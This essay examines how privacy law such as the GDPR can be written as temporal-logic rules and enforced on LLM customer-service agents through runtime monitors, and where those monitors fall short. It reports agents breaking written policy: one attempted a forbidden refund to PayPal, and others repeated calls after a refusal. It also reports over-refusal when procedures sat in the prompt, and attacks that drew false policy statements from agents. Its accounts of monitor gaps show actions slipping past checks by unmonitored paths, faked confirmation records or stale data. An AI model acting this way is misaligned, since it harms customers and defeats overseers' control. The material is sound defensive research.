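The formula for Article 6(1) checks only that the organisation claimed a legal ground. Arfelt and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether the claim would hold up in court. They formalised parts of eight of the GDPR's 99 articles. Many of the other articles concern regulators or the internal organisation of a company, and some, such as the principle that personal data must be accurate, require interpretation. Arfelt and colleagues propose that programs check that messages and deletions happen when they should, and that human auditors sample the contents. A program could confirm that the retailer answered a customer's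 request for her data within 30 days, but a person would have to judge whether the answer was complete.

In *Enforcing the GDPR*, Hublet, Basin and Krstić (2023) moved from detecting violations to preventing them. This requires an engineer to also declare whether the enforcing program can stop, cause or only observe each event. In their specification, the program can stop a use of data and cause an erasure, but only observe consent. Their formulas cover use by purpose and consent, and the rights to access, rectify, erase, restrict and object. The formulas do not cover data minimisation, storage limitation or whether a claimed legal ground is valid, which the researchers say no program can check. In May 2023, 66% of the violations listed on a public tracker of GDPR fines involved articles for which their system offers at least a starting point. They call this a rough upper estimate, and it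 looks generous, since the list of articles includes Article 25 itself.

Even the duties that look most mechanical involve choices. The GDPR requires a controller to act on an erasure request without undue delay and within one month. Hublet and colleagues offer one formula that erases at once and another that may wait up to 30 days. If a customer makes her request on 31 January, the month ends on the last day of February, so a program that waited the full 30 days would be late. The GDPR's right to rectification covers only inaccurate data, but their formula for it requires the system to accept any new value the person supplies, because a log does not show which value is true. The retailer's accuracy rule has the same gap, since a formula can ensure that a requested correction is made but not that the agent's statements were right to begin with.

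### Norms about the flow of information

An older line of work starts from a theory of privacy instead of a statute. In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy means the appropriate flow of information, rather than secrecy or individual control. A flow is appropriate if it conforms to the legitimate norms of its context. A patient, for example, expects her doctor to pass her test results to a specialist but not to her employer. Egelman's *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity* lists five parameters for describing a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information moves. According to *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, contextual integrity has become a dominant theory of privacy, perhaps the dominant one, among policy-oriented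 scholars in law and computer science.

In *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2006), Barth, Datta, Nissenbaum and colleagues expressed some aspects of the theory in temporal logic. Their norms can allow or forbid a transmission of information, and can depend on what the people involved did earlier or must do later. They found that the model could express many notions of privacy in three American statutes, which cover health records, children's online data and financial institutions. Standard procedures for temporal logic could then answer several questions about compliance.

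*GoldCoin* (2024), which applies the theory to language models, gives a compact example from the health statute. A norm permits a flow if the sender and the recipient are both doctors, the subject is a patient, the information is a blood test result and the purpose is treatment planning. The retailer's address rule fits the same template:

sender = the retailer's agent ∧ recipient = the contracted courier ∧ subject = the customer ∧ type = address ∧ purpose = delivery

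The sign ∧ means "and", so the rule permits the flow only if all five conditions hold. A program can read the recipient from the tool call, but it needs another way to determine whether the text of an email contains an address and what the purpose is.

The *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (2016) recounts that Barth and colleagues specified norms in a first-order logic but could enforce only the propositional version, which uses a fixed list of true-or-false statements and cannot make general statements about all customers. Later researchers closed much of this gap with restricted first-order languages and more compact ways of storing the relevant history. The logic still takes the norms as given, whereas contextual integrity also involves judging whether they are legitimate.

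### The identity rule as a formula

Within a single run, the identity rule needs only an earlier successful check of the same customer. The retailer's log covers many conversations, and there the simple version is dangerous: a customer who verified herself last spring would make it permissible to open her order today for anyone who asks. A safer formula ties the check to the conversation and limits its age:

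□ ∀c, o. (OpenOrder(c, o) → ∃u. (Owner(o, u) ∧ (¬Ended(c) S≤900 Verified(c, u))))

In words, whenever the agent opens an order in a conversation, the retailer has confirmed the identity of the order's owner in that conversation within the last 900 seconds, and the conversation has not ended since.

The box □ means "always", so the condition applies at every point in the log. ∀ means "for all", here every conversation c and every order o. OpenOrder(c, o) is the event in which the agent opens order o during conversation c. The arrow → means that whenever the left side occurs, the right side must hold. ∃u means "there is some customer u", and Owner(o, u) means that the database records u as the owner of order o. ¬ means "not", and Ended(c) is the event that closes the conversation. S means "since", and ≤900 limits it to the past 900 seconds. Verified(c, u) is the event in which the identity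 service confirms that the person in conversation c is customer u.

Suppose the identity service confirms customer 204 in conversation 17, and two minutes later the agent opens her order, 5081. The formula holds. If the agent opens the order again 1,000 seconds after the check, or opens it in conversation 18, where no customer has been verified, the formula is false at that moment.

Rules that sound equivalent can permit different things. An engineer might instead have written that if an order has an owner, the agent must have verified that owner. An order placed by a guest without an account has no recorded owner, so the requirement would not apply to it and the agent could open the order for anybody. The version above blocks guest orders altogether, which is safe but will annoy guests, and the retailer would need another way to verify them.

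The source of each event matters as much as the formula. In *Mechanizing Privacy by Design*, Basin, Hublet and colleagues (2025) point out that a program could, logically, satisfy a consent rule by logging consent every time it processed data. The specification therefore has to forbid the enforcing program from creating consent events. Similarly, if the retailer's software recorded a verification whenever the model wrote "I have confirmed your identity", the model could satisfy the formula with a false sentence. The verification event has to come from the identity service, through a channel the model cannot write to.

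### Where the necessity rule needs a judgement

The necessity rule has a similar shape on paper:

□ ∀c, f, u. (Read(c, f, u) → ∃p. (Purpose(c, p) ∧ Needed(f, p)))

Whenever the agent reads field f of customer u's record in conversation c, the conversation must serve some purpose p for which the field is needed. The log can supply the Read events, but it doesn't contain purposes or the fields each one requires unless someone adds them.

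*On Purpose and by Necessity* (Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt, 2018) supplies the purpose in a practical way, by treating each business process as a purpose. Program code rarely represents why it uses data, but companies do describe their business processes, such as registering a customer or fulfilling an order, and each process has a purpose. The paper describes a company by a set P of processes, a set D of kinds of data, a relation DC that lists which process collects which data, and a relation DU that lists which process uses which data. In its example, an online retailer's registration process collects a card number, and the purchase process uses that number.

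A program can then easily generate a privacy notice by writing "We use d for p" for each pair in DU, or compare an existing notice with DU. It can also find data that no process uses, which the controller doesn't need. If the example retailer dropped targeted marketing, no remaining process would use customers' order histories. Either the shop could not lawfully keep them, or its description of its processes was incomplete. The second explanation seems more likely, because a real shop keeps orders for returns and accounts. The check is useful for exposing such omissions.

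But data can be used without being necessary. Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt ask whether a shop needs a card number if it could send an invoice, and leave such questions to auditors. Recital 39 of the GDPR allows processing only if the purpose could not reasonably be fulfilled by other means. Checking this requires comparing what the shop did with what it could have done, and a trace records only what it did. *Mechanizing Privacy by Design* therefore describes data minimisation as something no program can enforce by observing individual executions. Arfelt and colleagues list the minimisation clause among those they encode, but a formula over single traces can cover only part of it, such as the ban on collecting data that is never used.

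A customer might ask, "Will my parcel arrive before my birthday?" The agent reads her date of birth, sees that her birthday is on Friday and tells her that the parcel will come on Thursday. Reading her date of birth helped the agent answer her question, but it could have given her the delivery date and let her compare it with her birthday. Two reasonable auditors looking at the same trace might disagree about whether the agent needed her date of birth.

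The retailer could test whether the agent needed the date of birth by replaying the conversation without it. If an ordinary program gives the same result for every value of a field, it did not need that field for the task. The test is less informative for a language model, because removing a field changes the model's input and can change its wording, or even its next tool call, for reasons unrelated to the request. Many replays could separate a real effect from chance, but they would show only that the date influenced the answer, not that the agent needed it. For example, a reply that ends by wishing the customer a happy birthday depends on the date of birth, even though the agent could have handled the request without it.

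Identifying the purpose is also harder with an agent. On a website, the customer selects "track my parcel", which starts a known process. In a conversation, she may ask about a parcel, complain about a charge and order wine within three messages. A second model could label each conversation with its purpose, as in the monitor Alamdari and colleagues describe, but the formula would be only as reliable as that model.

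The retailer can still get a useful guarantee by deciding in advance which data each purpose needs. It can draw up a table of purposes and permitted fields, have a lawyer review it, and let the agent read a field only if the table lists it for a purpose the customer has selected. The table would allow a date of birth for wine but never for parcels. A program can guarantee that the agent keeps to the table. A lawyer still has to judge whether the table correctly states what each purpose needs, but can review 30 rows far more carefully than 20,000 conversations a day.

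### Objections to putting privacy law into code

The legal scholars Bert-Jaap Koops and Ronald Leenes have argued that privacy law cannot be hardcoded. Some of the best evidence for this comes from researchers who formalise the law. Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt describe a shop whose staff can send any message to every registered customer. The message might warn of a courier strike, advertise a product or ask for votes in an election. The same code runs in each case, so analysing it cannot reveal the message's purpose. The three researchers reply that the formal model can include people, such as a manager who must confirm that a text is an advertisement before the system sends it.

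Human review works well for a shop that sends one campaign a week, but poorly for an agent that composes every reply afresh. If a reviewer spent one minute on each of the retailer's 20,000 daily conversations, the work would take about 333 hours a day, or about 42 full-time staff. The objection applies to all software, but it applies to much more of a system's behaviour when the system uses a language model. It is weaker for tool calls, which have fixed formats, and a retailer can require human approval for the few that are both rare and serious.

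Bygrave (2017), in *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, supports the aim of Article 25, arguing that a system's architecture can shape conduct more effectively than legislation or contracts alone. But he finds that the article leaves its parameters and methods unclear, is not written clearly for engineers, and offers too few incentives. He wrote before the GDPR applied. Fines such as the 150 million euros imposed on Meta under Article 25(1) have since weakened the complaint about incentives, and the EDPB's guidelines have explained some of the terms. An engineer still can't learn from the article or the guidelines how recent an identity check must be. The defence of this vagueness is that a statute that set a specific number would become outdated and suit few systems.

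Vagueness also affects who defines compliance. The final text of Article 25 carries over little of the earlier debate on privacy by design, so the courts will have to supply much of its meaning. Until they do, companies largely interpret the duty for themselves. Formalisation can make this worse, because the engineer who chooses 900 seconds or forgets about guest orders is making a legal decision that a lawyer may never see.

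Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024) offer the most promising reply in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*. They propose that a technical expert and a legal expert write the specification together, as in pair programming. The two first agree on what each event means in law and in the software, then draft a formula that both can read. Neither could certify the result alone. A company that works this way leaves a record that a regulator can dispute line by line. Putting the same decisions into a prompt or a trained classifier leaves no such record, because nobody can read a classifier's weights to find out what it treats as "necessary". This makes the criticism considerably stronger for language models.

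Another complaint is that the law fits engineering practice badly. Privacy engineers distinguish "hard" privacy, which uses cryptography to keep data from the controller, from "soft" privacy, which accepts that the controller will hold the data and gives people tools such as consent settings and dashboards. Article 25 gives little guidance on which to use. *Mechanizing Privacy by Design* offers a partial remedy for soft privacy. Developers declare the personal data, the purposes and the code that serves each purpose, and a tool generates the checks. In a course exercise, 60 students built the same application by hand and with the tool. With the tool, they took a third less time and their programs were on average 64% less prone to privacy violations. The tool depends on developers knowing which purpose each piece of code serves, so it suits agents poorly. A function that displays a profile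 has one purpose, but an agent may open an order to trace a parcel, settle a complaint or suggest another purchase.

Ruohonen (2025), in *"By design" principles considered harmful*, argues that the many "by design" principles in EU law contradict one another. Openness by design conflicts with security by default, as when Finland openly published location data that allegedly included sensitive details of critical infrastructure. The EU's Data Act promotes people's access to data from the products they use, while its Cyber Resilience Act requires those products to process as little data as possible. Ruohonen proposes that lawmakers apply a proportionality test before adding another such principle.

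Formalisation gives limited help here by turning a vague tension into a specific conflict. For example, when an application combines data from two users, showing the result to one of them may violate the other's consent. *Enforcing the GDPR*, by Hublet and colleagues, puts consent above access in this case and describes the approach as conservative. A formula can show that the two rights conflict, but somebody has to decide which prevails. Any software faces much the same problem, though agents make the conflict between keeping replayable records and minimising data more acute.

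A design can also protect one right by weakening others. *When data protection by design and data subject rights clash* (Veale, Binns and Ausloos, 2018) describes a trial in which Transport for London collected more than 500 million connection requests from phones at 54 Underground stations. The agency scrambled each device's identifier with a secret value, as regulators' guidance suggested. But movements can identify people even without a device identifier, and earlier research had found that four points in space and time single out the vast majority of individuals in a dataset. A capable attacker might therefore still identify passengers. Yet an agency that avoids re-identifying people cannot safely find one passenger's records when she asks to see or erase them, because a wrong guess would give her someone else's journeys.

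Veale and colleagues suggest that controllers using such measures also build parallel systems that can fulfil people's rights, and state the trade-offs openly in impact assessments and in the information they give users. A formal specification should therefore include those rights as well as secrecy. A design that satisfies a formula about disclosure may make erasure impossible, and nobody will notice if erasure has no formula. The concern is greater if the retailer or its supplier trains a language model on customers' conversations, because the model does not store one person's data in a database row that an engineer can find and delete.

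### Errors in translation

All of this assumes that the formula means what the law means, but even formulas validated by legal experts can misstate the law. DAPRECO, the most comprehensive formal version of the GDPR, contains 966 formulas, a small portion of which legal experts validated. Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić converted the collection into temporal logic and examined one of the validated provisions, Article 7(1), which requires a controller that relies on consent to be able to demonstrate it. They found that the formula imposed this duty only when the consent and the processing happened at the same moment. Under that formula, a retailer that used a customer's data on Tuesday would not have to be able to demonstrate the consent she gave on Monday.

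The repair was a single operator, "once", which means "at some time in the past or present". The researchers found many other problems in the provisions they checked from seven articles, including unclear events and time handled incorrectly. These findings call for some caution because the researchers had to reconstruct what parts of the original notation meant and had no lawyers on the project. Their corrected formula also seems too narrow. It covers only processing by a processor that a controller has nominated, so, read literally, it places no duty on a retailer that handles the data itself.

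The GDPR formulas of Arfelt and colleagues also contained errors. According to Hublet and colleagues, an omission in one formula allowed any user's consent to justify using someone else's data, and another formula let an organisation override an objection by claiming the same legal ground again. Specialists wrote these formulas, and four years passed before a team that included one of them, David Basin, published the corrections.

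Writing formulas by hand is slow, and a retailer's policies change often, so developers have begun to give the task to language models, a practice researchers call autoformalisation. The 2026 paper *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* applies it to agents' instructions, and Alamdari and colleagues expect many of the rules in their own monitoring system to be produced this way. Their experiments give reason for caution, because language models became markedly less accurate at reasoning about patterns of events over time as the events lay further apart and as the number of rules and propositions grew. The experiments tested how well models judge sequences, not how well they write formulas, but the human experts' most conspicuous mistakes also involved time. Alamdari and colleagues therefore use the model to label individual events and a conventional algorithm to reason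 about their order.

Even a model that translates well is likely to make mistakes in a long policy. If it has a 95% chance of translating each clause correctly, independently of the others, it will get a 40-clause policy entirely right only about 13% of the time. A single mistake may be serious. For example, if the model turns "verify the customer before opening her order" into a formula that accepts a check of any customer, anyone with an account could open anyone's order.

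A proof cannot catch this kind of error. Let T be the set of traces the agent can produce, F the set that satisfies the formula, and L the set that is lawful. The proof shows that T lies inside F. The retailer wants to know that T lies inside L, which follows if F also lies inside L. But nobody can prove that F lies inside L, because L has no formal definition apart from attempts like F. If the translation is wrong, the proof is still valid, but it does not establish whether the agent obeys the law.

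Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić set four requirements for a specification: a program must be able to enforce it, the system must be able to report and control the relevant events, it must be faithful to the law, and experts must be able to understand it. Automatic tools can check only the first. They would not catch a formula that wrongly omits the words "the same customer", because it is just as enforceable as the correct one.

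If the formula is stricter than the law, F still lies inside L and the proof is still useful, but the agent is less helpful. If the formula is more permissive than the law, the agent can break the law while passing every check. A retailer might therefore prefer strict translations when in doubt, but applying one duty too strictly can breach another. For example, an agent that refuses to show an order to anyone it cannot verify within 15 minutes may also refuse a customer who has a right to see her own data.

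The best available test of a formula is to have a lawyer write short example traces, some lawful and some unlawful, before seeing the formula, and then check that it classifies them correctly. For the identity rule, the traces should include a stranger who asks for a verified customer's order, a guest without an account, and a conversation that resumes the next morning. The examples cannot cover every case, but a lawyer can judge them without learning temporal logic, and whoever or whatever wrote the formula could not have fit it to them.

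## Checking every action outside the model

Once the retailer has a formula it trusts, it needs a program that applies the formula to each tool call before the call takes effect. Such a program is called a reference monitor. The lecture slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* trace the idea to Anderson (1972) and list three requirements: the monitor gets control at every event the policy covers, it blocks any event that would violate the policy, and attackers cannot subvert it. If a monitor meets these requirements, the model's randomness doesn't matter for the rules the monitor can express.

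### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a customer in conversation 17 asks where her parcel is, and the model outputs a call to open order 5081. So far the call is only text. The next steps roughly follow the sequence in *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), which describes a monitor for agents that use tools.

Ordinary software parses the text and checks that the tool exists and that the order number has the right form. The monitor then looks up the owner of order 5081 in the database and reads the log of earlier events in the conversation, neither of which the model can write. If the owner is customer 204 and the identity service confirmed that customer's identity two minutes ago, the call may run. The monitor logs its permission before the tool starts and adds the outcome afterwards. Without this record, an agent that got no answer to a refund request could issue the refund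 twice.

A monitor must refuse a call when it can't get the evidence needed to check it. Suppose a rule lets the agent open any order that isn't under investigation for fraud, and the fraud database is down. A monitor that treated the missing response as "no investigation" would let the agent open every order, including those under investigation. LeanGuard distinguishes an error from a negative answer, and refuses the call if any relevant check ends in an error.

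When the monitor refuses a call, it can report only that the call did not run, or it can also name the violated rule and add a hint. Sankar and colleagues found that agents repeated the same forbidden call after 30% of refusals without an explanation and 22% of refusals with one. They also built a repair tool that searches for a similar call the policy permits. In tests on recorded runs, it found one for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by wrong argument values, in a median of two milliseconds. Most of these repairs sent a refund to the original payment method, which the policy allows but the customer may not want. The tool cannot repair a missing identity check by editing the call, because the agent has to go back and verify the customer.

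### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) set out the limits of this approach. Schneider considered monitors that see only the steps a program has taken so far. They cannot predict its later steps or examine what it might have done instead. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. If P is the set of permitted runs, the defining condition is:

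σ ∉ P → ∃u ≤ σ. ∀v. uv ∉ P

In words, every forbidden run σ has a finite beginning u that no continuation v can turn into a permitted run. A monitor has to decide whether to stop a run based only on the steps so far. If a forbidden run has no such beginning, it could still become a permitted run at every step, so a monitor that stopped it would also stop permitted runs. The identity rule meets this condition, but the necessity rule does not, because it depends on what the agent could have done instead.

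A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties, because it cannot prevent every event it observes. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, distinguishes the actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe, and gives exact conditions under which a policy is enforceable. The retailer's monitor can refuse to open an order 1,000 seconds after the identity check, but it cannot enforce a rule that every customer gets an answer within 1,000 seconds, because it has no action to refuse when the time runs out.

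A duty to act eventually, such as sending a confirmation after changing an address, is harder still. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) write such a duty as G(trigger → F response), meaning that whenever the trigger occurs, the response occurs at some later point. Because no unfinished run can violate this rule, their monitor, ContrAgent, keeps the duty pending, reminds the agent at the end of the session, and records a failure if the agent still doesn't act.

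ContrAgent also supports a stricter rule, under which the response must be the agent's next action. A monitor can enforce this rule by blocking every other action, but that does not ensure the model sends an email, since the model may just stop. The retailer would do better to have ordinary software send the confirmation whenever an address changes.

### How Agent-C checks a call

In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built Agent-C, a monitor for rules much like the identity rule. Engineers write the rules with five predicates. `Before` requires an earlier call, `After` requires a later one, `Forall` restricts every call to a tool, `Exists` requires at least one call, and `Seq` requires two calls in a given order. Rules can refer to a call's arguments, the outputs of earlier calls, and facts that read-only functions fetch from the tools' databases.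 The database facts are necessary because a trace may not show who owns an order.

In this language, a simple version of the identity rule is:

Before(OpenOrder(o), true, VerifyCustomer(e), output = owner(o))

Before the agent opens order o, it must have called the identity check with some email address e, and the check must have returned the customer who owns o. The word "true" means the rule applies to every order.

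Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic. Let T_t be the tool called at step t, x_t its arguments and y_t its output:

∀t. (T_t = OpenOrder → ∃t′ < t. (T_t′ = VerifyCustomer ∧ y_t′ = owner(x_t)))

Agent-C then uses an SMT solver, a program that checks whether formulas about numbers, text and similar data can all be true together. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C writes a second formula describing the trace with that call added. The solver checks whether some completed run could satisfy both formulas. If the agent's first call opens order 5081, there is no earlier step t′, so the formulas contradict each other and Agent-C blocks the call before it reaches the tool. If the agent first verified customer 204, who owns the order, the formulas are consistent and the call goes ahead.

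An action passes the check if at least one possible continuation would comply. If every continuation had to comply, a rule that the agent must close each file it opens would forbid opening any file, because the agent might never close it.

Agent-C checks each tool call while the model is still generating it. With an open-weight model, whose token probabilities are available to the surrounding software, Agent-C has the model generate the tool's name and then each argument, and redraws any argument of the wrong type. Once the arguments are complete, it fetches the database facts and runs the solver. If the solver finds a violation, Agent-C returns to the point before the tool's name and samples again, with a penalty that discourages the same choice. Companies that host closed models do not expose all these probabilities, so with those models Agent-C has to request the whole call again. If the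 attempts run out, it adds an error message to the model's next input.

Backtracking discards fewer tokens than asking the model again. With the small model Qwen3-8B on retail tasks, Kamath and colleagues report about 18 discarded tokens per model call with backtracking and 257 without it. The agent completed 42% of the tasks with backtracking and 37% without it, and broke no rules in either case.

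Agent-C builds on constrained decoding, which on its own guarantees only that the output has the right format. At each step, the decoding software excludes every token that could not continue a valid output under a given grammar, such as the grammar of a tool call. But a call to open order 5081 has the right format whether or not the customer has proved who she is. Format was also a minor problem in the tests by Sankar and colleagues, where only 17 of the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped had badly formed arguments.

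### The proof and its assumptions

Kamath and colleagues prove by induction that Agent-C keeps a compliant trace compliant, and the same argument works for any sound monitor. Agent-C returns a tool call only after the solver has accepted the trace with that call added, except for the call that records an error, which changes nothing and appears in no rule. Running a tool adds its output to the trace, but no rule may refer to the output of the call being checked or of any later call, so adding the output cannot make the trace break a rule. Every run that Agent-C marks as safely ended therefore complied throughout.

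The theorem does not cover every way a run can end. If the model stops while an After rule still requires a call, Agent-C marks the run as ended in error. This detects the breach without preventing it, as we would expect from Schneider's result.

Applying the theorem to a real shop requires several assumptions. Every consequential action must pass through Agent-C. The functions that fetch database facts must return the right answers, and no other process may change the tools' data during the run. The solver must be sound. It has a two-minute limit, but a call proceeds only if the solver returns a definite yes, so a timeout should leave the customer without an answer but not expose anyone's data. The theorem also takes the rules as given, including any errors made in translating them from the law.

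The identity rule shows how these assumptions can conceal problems. Agent-C's predicates put events in order but do not measure time, so the retailer would need an extra function that returns the seconds since the last identity check. LeanGuard's operators accept time limits directly. A more serious problem is what counts as verification. In the retail policy that Kamath and colleagues used, the agent may identify a customer by her email address, and their rule accepts a successful lookup of that address. A former partner who knows her address would pass the check, so Agent-C would let him see her order while enforcing the rule perfectly.

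### Rules in the prompt and rules in a monitor

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and each domain has a written policy. The table shows their results for the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on ordinary retail tasks, but the times are averages over both domains. DynaGuard is a language model that judges whether an action breaks a written policy, and AgentSpec is a rule-based monitor.

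| Guard | Tasks with a violation | Tasks completed within the policy | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 25.5% | 333 s |
| DynaGuard | 22.9% | 9.6% | 494 s |
| AgentSpec | 15.9% | 37.4% | 409 s |
| Agent-C | 0% | 53.3% | 480 s |

The proof already implies the zero result, so the test mainly confirms that the code matches the algorithm. The completion figures count a task as failed if the agent broke a rule to finish it, so part of Agent-C's lead over the unguarded agent comes from this definition. Agent-C increased running time by 44%.

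Agents without a guard had only their instructions to stop them from breaking the policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the strongest models of late 2025, broke the retail policy in 7% of ordinary tasks. The researchers also wrote 17 retail tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden, and the model broke the policy in 76% of them. In one, a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to PayPal, and the model tried to issue it even though its instructions explicitly forbade this. Seventeen tasks are too few for a precise rate, and newer models may do better, but the retailer would have to test each new model.

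Detailed instructions can also make an agent refuse too much. Xiao and colleagues used SOPBench, which tests whether agents follow operating procedures in seven service domains. With the procedure in the prompt, the agent blocked 94% of forbidden requests, up from 32%, but its success rate on permitted requests fell from 91% to 64%. ContrAgent, which enforced the same procedures from outside the model, blocked 98% of forbidden requests and succeeded on 90% of permitted ones, adding about an eighth of a second per task. With a weaker model, the prompt blocked 45% of forbidden requests, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

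Instructions only change how likely a model is to attempt an action, so it can still output one that contradicts them. A limit outside the model applies whatever the model attempts. For example, if the system running the model has no network connection, nothing the model outputs can reach the network.

### What the other systems prove

AgentSpec comes with no proof that its rules are sufficient. An engineer writes each rule as a triggering event, conditions to test and a response, such as blocking the call. According to Kamath and colleagues, the rules cannot refer to data held by the tools, and in their tests AgentSpec failed to enforce restrictions on cancelling flights. They wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, so its developers might have got better results. Still, the 16% violation rate shows that a deterministic guard can let many violations through.

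Xiao and colleagues describe VeriGuard, in which a language model writes the policy code and a formal verifier checks it before deployment. The proof concerns the guard's code, and somebody still has to state correctly what that code should do. A related system, which Zwerdling and colleagues presented at the EMNLP conference in 2025, turns a company's policy documents into guard code in advance and runs that code before each tool call.

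*NOMOS* (2026) gives an idea of how often generated guards go wrong. A language model extracts rules from a written policy, a separate program checks them for structural defects, and a gate then applies them deterministically, taking microseconds per decision. The share of state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in one set of tests and from 30.8% to 6.9% in another. Because the gate is deterministic, the remaining violations presumably come from policy clauses that the extracted rules omit or misstate. Removing one of the structural checks let attacks succeed in 2% to 14% of cases, depending on the test suite.

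LeanGuard has the most thorough proof of the group. It implements both its policies and its checking program in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs about programs. When an engineer builds a policy, Lean confirms that the checker permits a call only if the recorded history satisfies the rules as temporal logic defines them. This happens once, so it doesn't delay calls. Agent-C's theorem is a written argument about an algorithm, and its solver must run on every call.

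Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models on 278 tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that adds a telecoms domain. Without a guard, the agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls across 2% of runs. With LeanGuard, they executed none. When refusals came with an explanation, overall task success went from 72.7% to 70.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. This overall figure understates the drop in retail, where success fell from 73.9% to 66.0%.

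The 2% can't be compared with Agent-C's 62%. Sankar and colleagues counted only forbidden calls that went through and changed data, and could not check after the fact whether customers had consented. Kamath and colleagues counted any breach of the policy, including looking up an order before identifying the customer.

### What a formal policy leaves out

LeanGuard's developers measured compliance in two ways. The first was to check for formal violations, which are executed calls that the Lean policy forbids. A program can identify these exactly by replaying the log. For the second, a language-model judge read each run and flagged it if an executed call seemed to break the original English policy. With LeanGuard and explanations switched on, there were no formal violations, by construction. The judge still flagged 6.5% of runs, compared with 9.7% without a guard.

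Sankar and colleagues sorted the 182 flagged calls from all the guarded runs. The Lean policy had no relevant rule for 69 of them, such as when agents transferred customers to a human too early or handled requests in the wrong order. These are the clearest omissions, because the written policy, or the judge's reading of it, covered more than the formula did.

Another 108 calls fell under rules that LeanGuard had checked and found satisfied. In some cases the judge was wrong because it lacked facts that LeanGuard had, such as a record that a customer's phone was abroad. In others the evidence was wrong, because the separate model used to simulate the customer confirmation screen sometimes recorded an approval that did not match what the customer had said. The proof guarantees that a confirmation record exists but not that the customer agreed. The remaining five calls only read data.

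Judges of this kind make mistakes, so 6.5% is only an estimate of the rate of unlawful or improper runs. It still shows that "no formal violations" does not mean "no violations".

A larger omission is harmful text in the agent's replies, which a monitor on tool calls does not check. In one group of customer-service and travel attacks, the attacker succeeded if the agent wrote something harmful, such as a false statement of company policy. These attacks worked in 41.0% of unguarded runs and 30.2% of guarded ones. The same gap affects the retailer's accuracy rule, because an agent can, without calling any tool, tell a customer that her last payment bounced.

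### Actions that never reach the monitor

A monitor can check only the actions that pass through it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect, including an ordinary tool call, a direct network connection and a job scheduled to run later. Only one of these paths is certain to pass through a gateway between the agent and its remote tools. Checks built into the harness, the software that runs the model and carries out its actions, cover five. A monitor in the operating system's kernel could in principle cover at least 13.

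Toyoda and colleagues then ran 15 fixed actions, which covered four of the paths, and compared each control's records with what the kernel had observed. No model was involved, so every run was the same. Harness checks combined with a gateway caught all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs and reading credentials, took effect without any check. A kernel-level control called ActPlane checked seven of those eight actions but missed one network action and all seven tool calls.

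Using both controls would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, but the two have access to different information. The kernel control can detect that a process opened a certain file but not which tool or conversation was involved, so it could not apply the identity rule. A covered action is not necessarily safe, because Toyoda and colleagues count an action as checked whether or not the control's decision was correct.

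For the retailer, removing paths is probably more reliable than monitoring them. A customer-service agent doesn't need a command line or software that runs code it has written. The order tool can hold the database password so the agent's process never has it, and the network can reject connections that don't go through the gateway. In the *guardscope* tests, such a network rule stopped both direct connections.

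### Changes between the check and the action

A monitor can check the right action against outdated facts. Suppose the agent wants to refund an order, and the monitor confirms that nobody has refunded it yet. If a human colleague then issues the refund before the agent's call goes through, the customer is refunded twice. Agent-C's theorem excludes this case by assuming that no other process changes the data, which is unrealistic for a shop with many employees and agents.

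Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured the problem with 16 types of operation on a real database. When they forced another writer to make a change between the check and the action, checking first produced unsafe writes in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as not checking at all. When changes arrived at random times, the rate was at most 0.2%. The retailer should still worry about the worst case, because an attacker may be able to time the change.

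The best remedy was to put the condition in the database command, so that the database issues the refund only if the order is still unrefunded. This produced no unsafe writes under the declared conditions and took about 0.2 milliseconds. A simpler guard that rejects the action if the record has changed at all was also safe, but it blocked 80% of harmless cases, such as an update to an audit field.

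The condition has to be complete, however. Zheng and colleagues tried five hazards that their declared conditions did not cover, such as an expired approval, and all five got past the database condition. They also found that guards can fail when they rely on evidence supplied by the model. Some guards compare the record's current version number with the number the agent expects. When the guard took the expected number from the model's output, unsafe writes occurred in 4.9% of decisions, because the model sometimes gave a wrong number that happened to match the changed record. No unsafe writes occurred when the surrounding software supplied the number.

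### False alarms

A monitor that refuses too much does not break the formal guarantee, but it can make the agent useless. LeanGuard includes an extreme test, on a separate benchmark of attacks, in which agents could read data but had no authority to change any. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, and success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecoms, where legitimate tasks rarely required a change, success on those tasks did not fall.

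*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replayed thousands of recorded runs from public benchmarks and found that a layer of generic rules raised alarms on 29.3% of harmless runs. At 20,000 conversations a day, that rate would mean about 5,900 needless interruptions. The rules classify tools by keywords and were not written for a particular business, and the paper calls this layer "a triage filter, not a gate". Zheng and colleagues repeat the 29.3% figure for formal monitors in their review of earlier work.

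Rules written for a specific application do much better. Xiao and colleagues replayed SOPBench runs from 23 models through rules based on each domain's published procedure. The rules wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of safe runs for 19 of the models, and 4.5% for the worst. False alarms would probably be more common elsewhere, since the benchmark supplies an unusually clear procedure to formalise. Even at a rate of 1%, they would interrupt 200 of the retailer's conversations a day.

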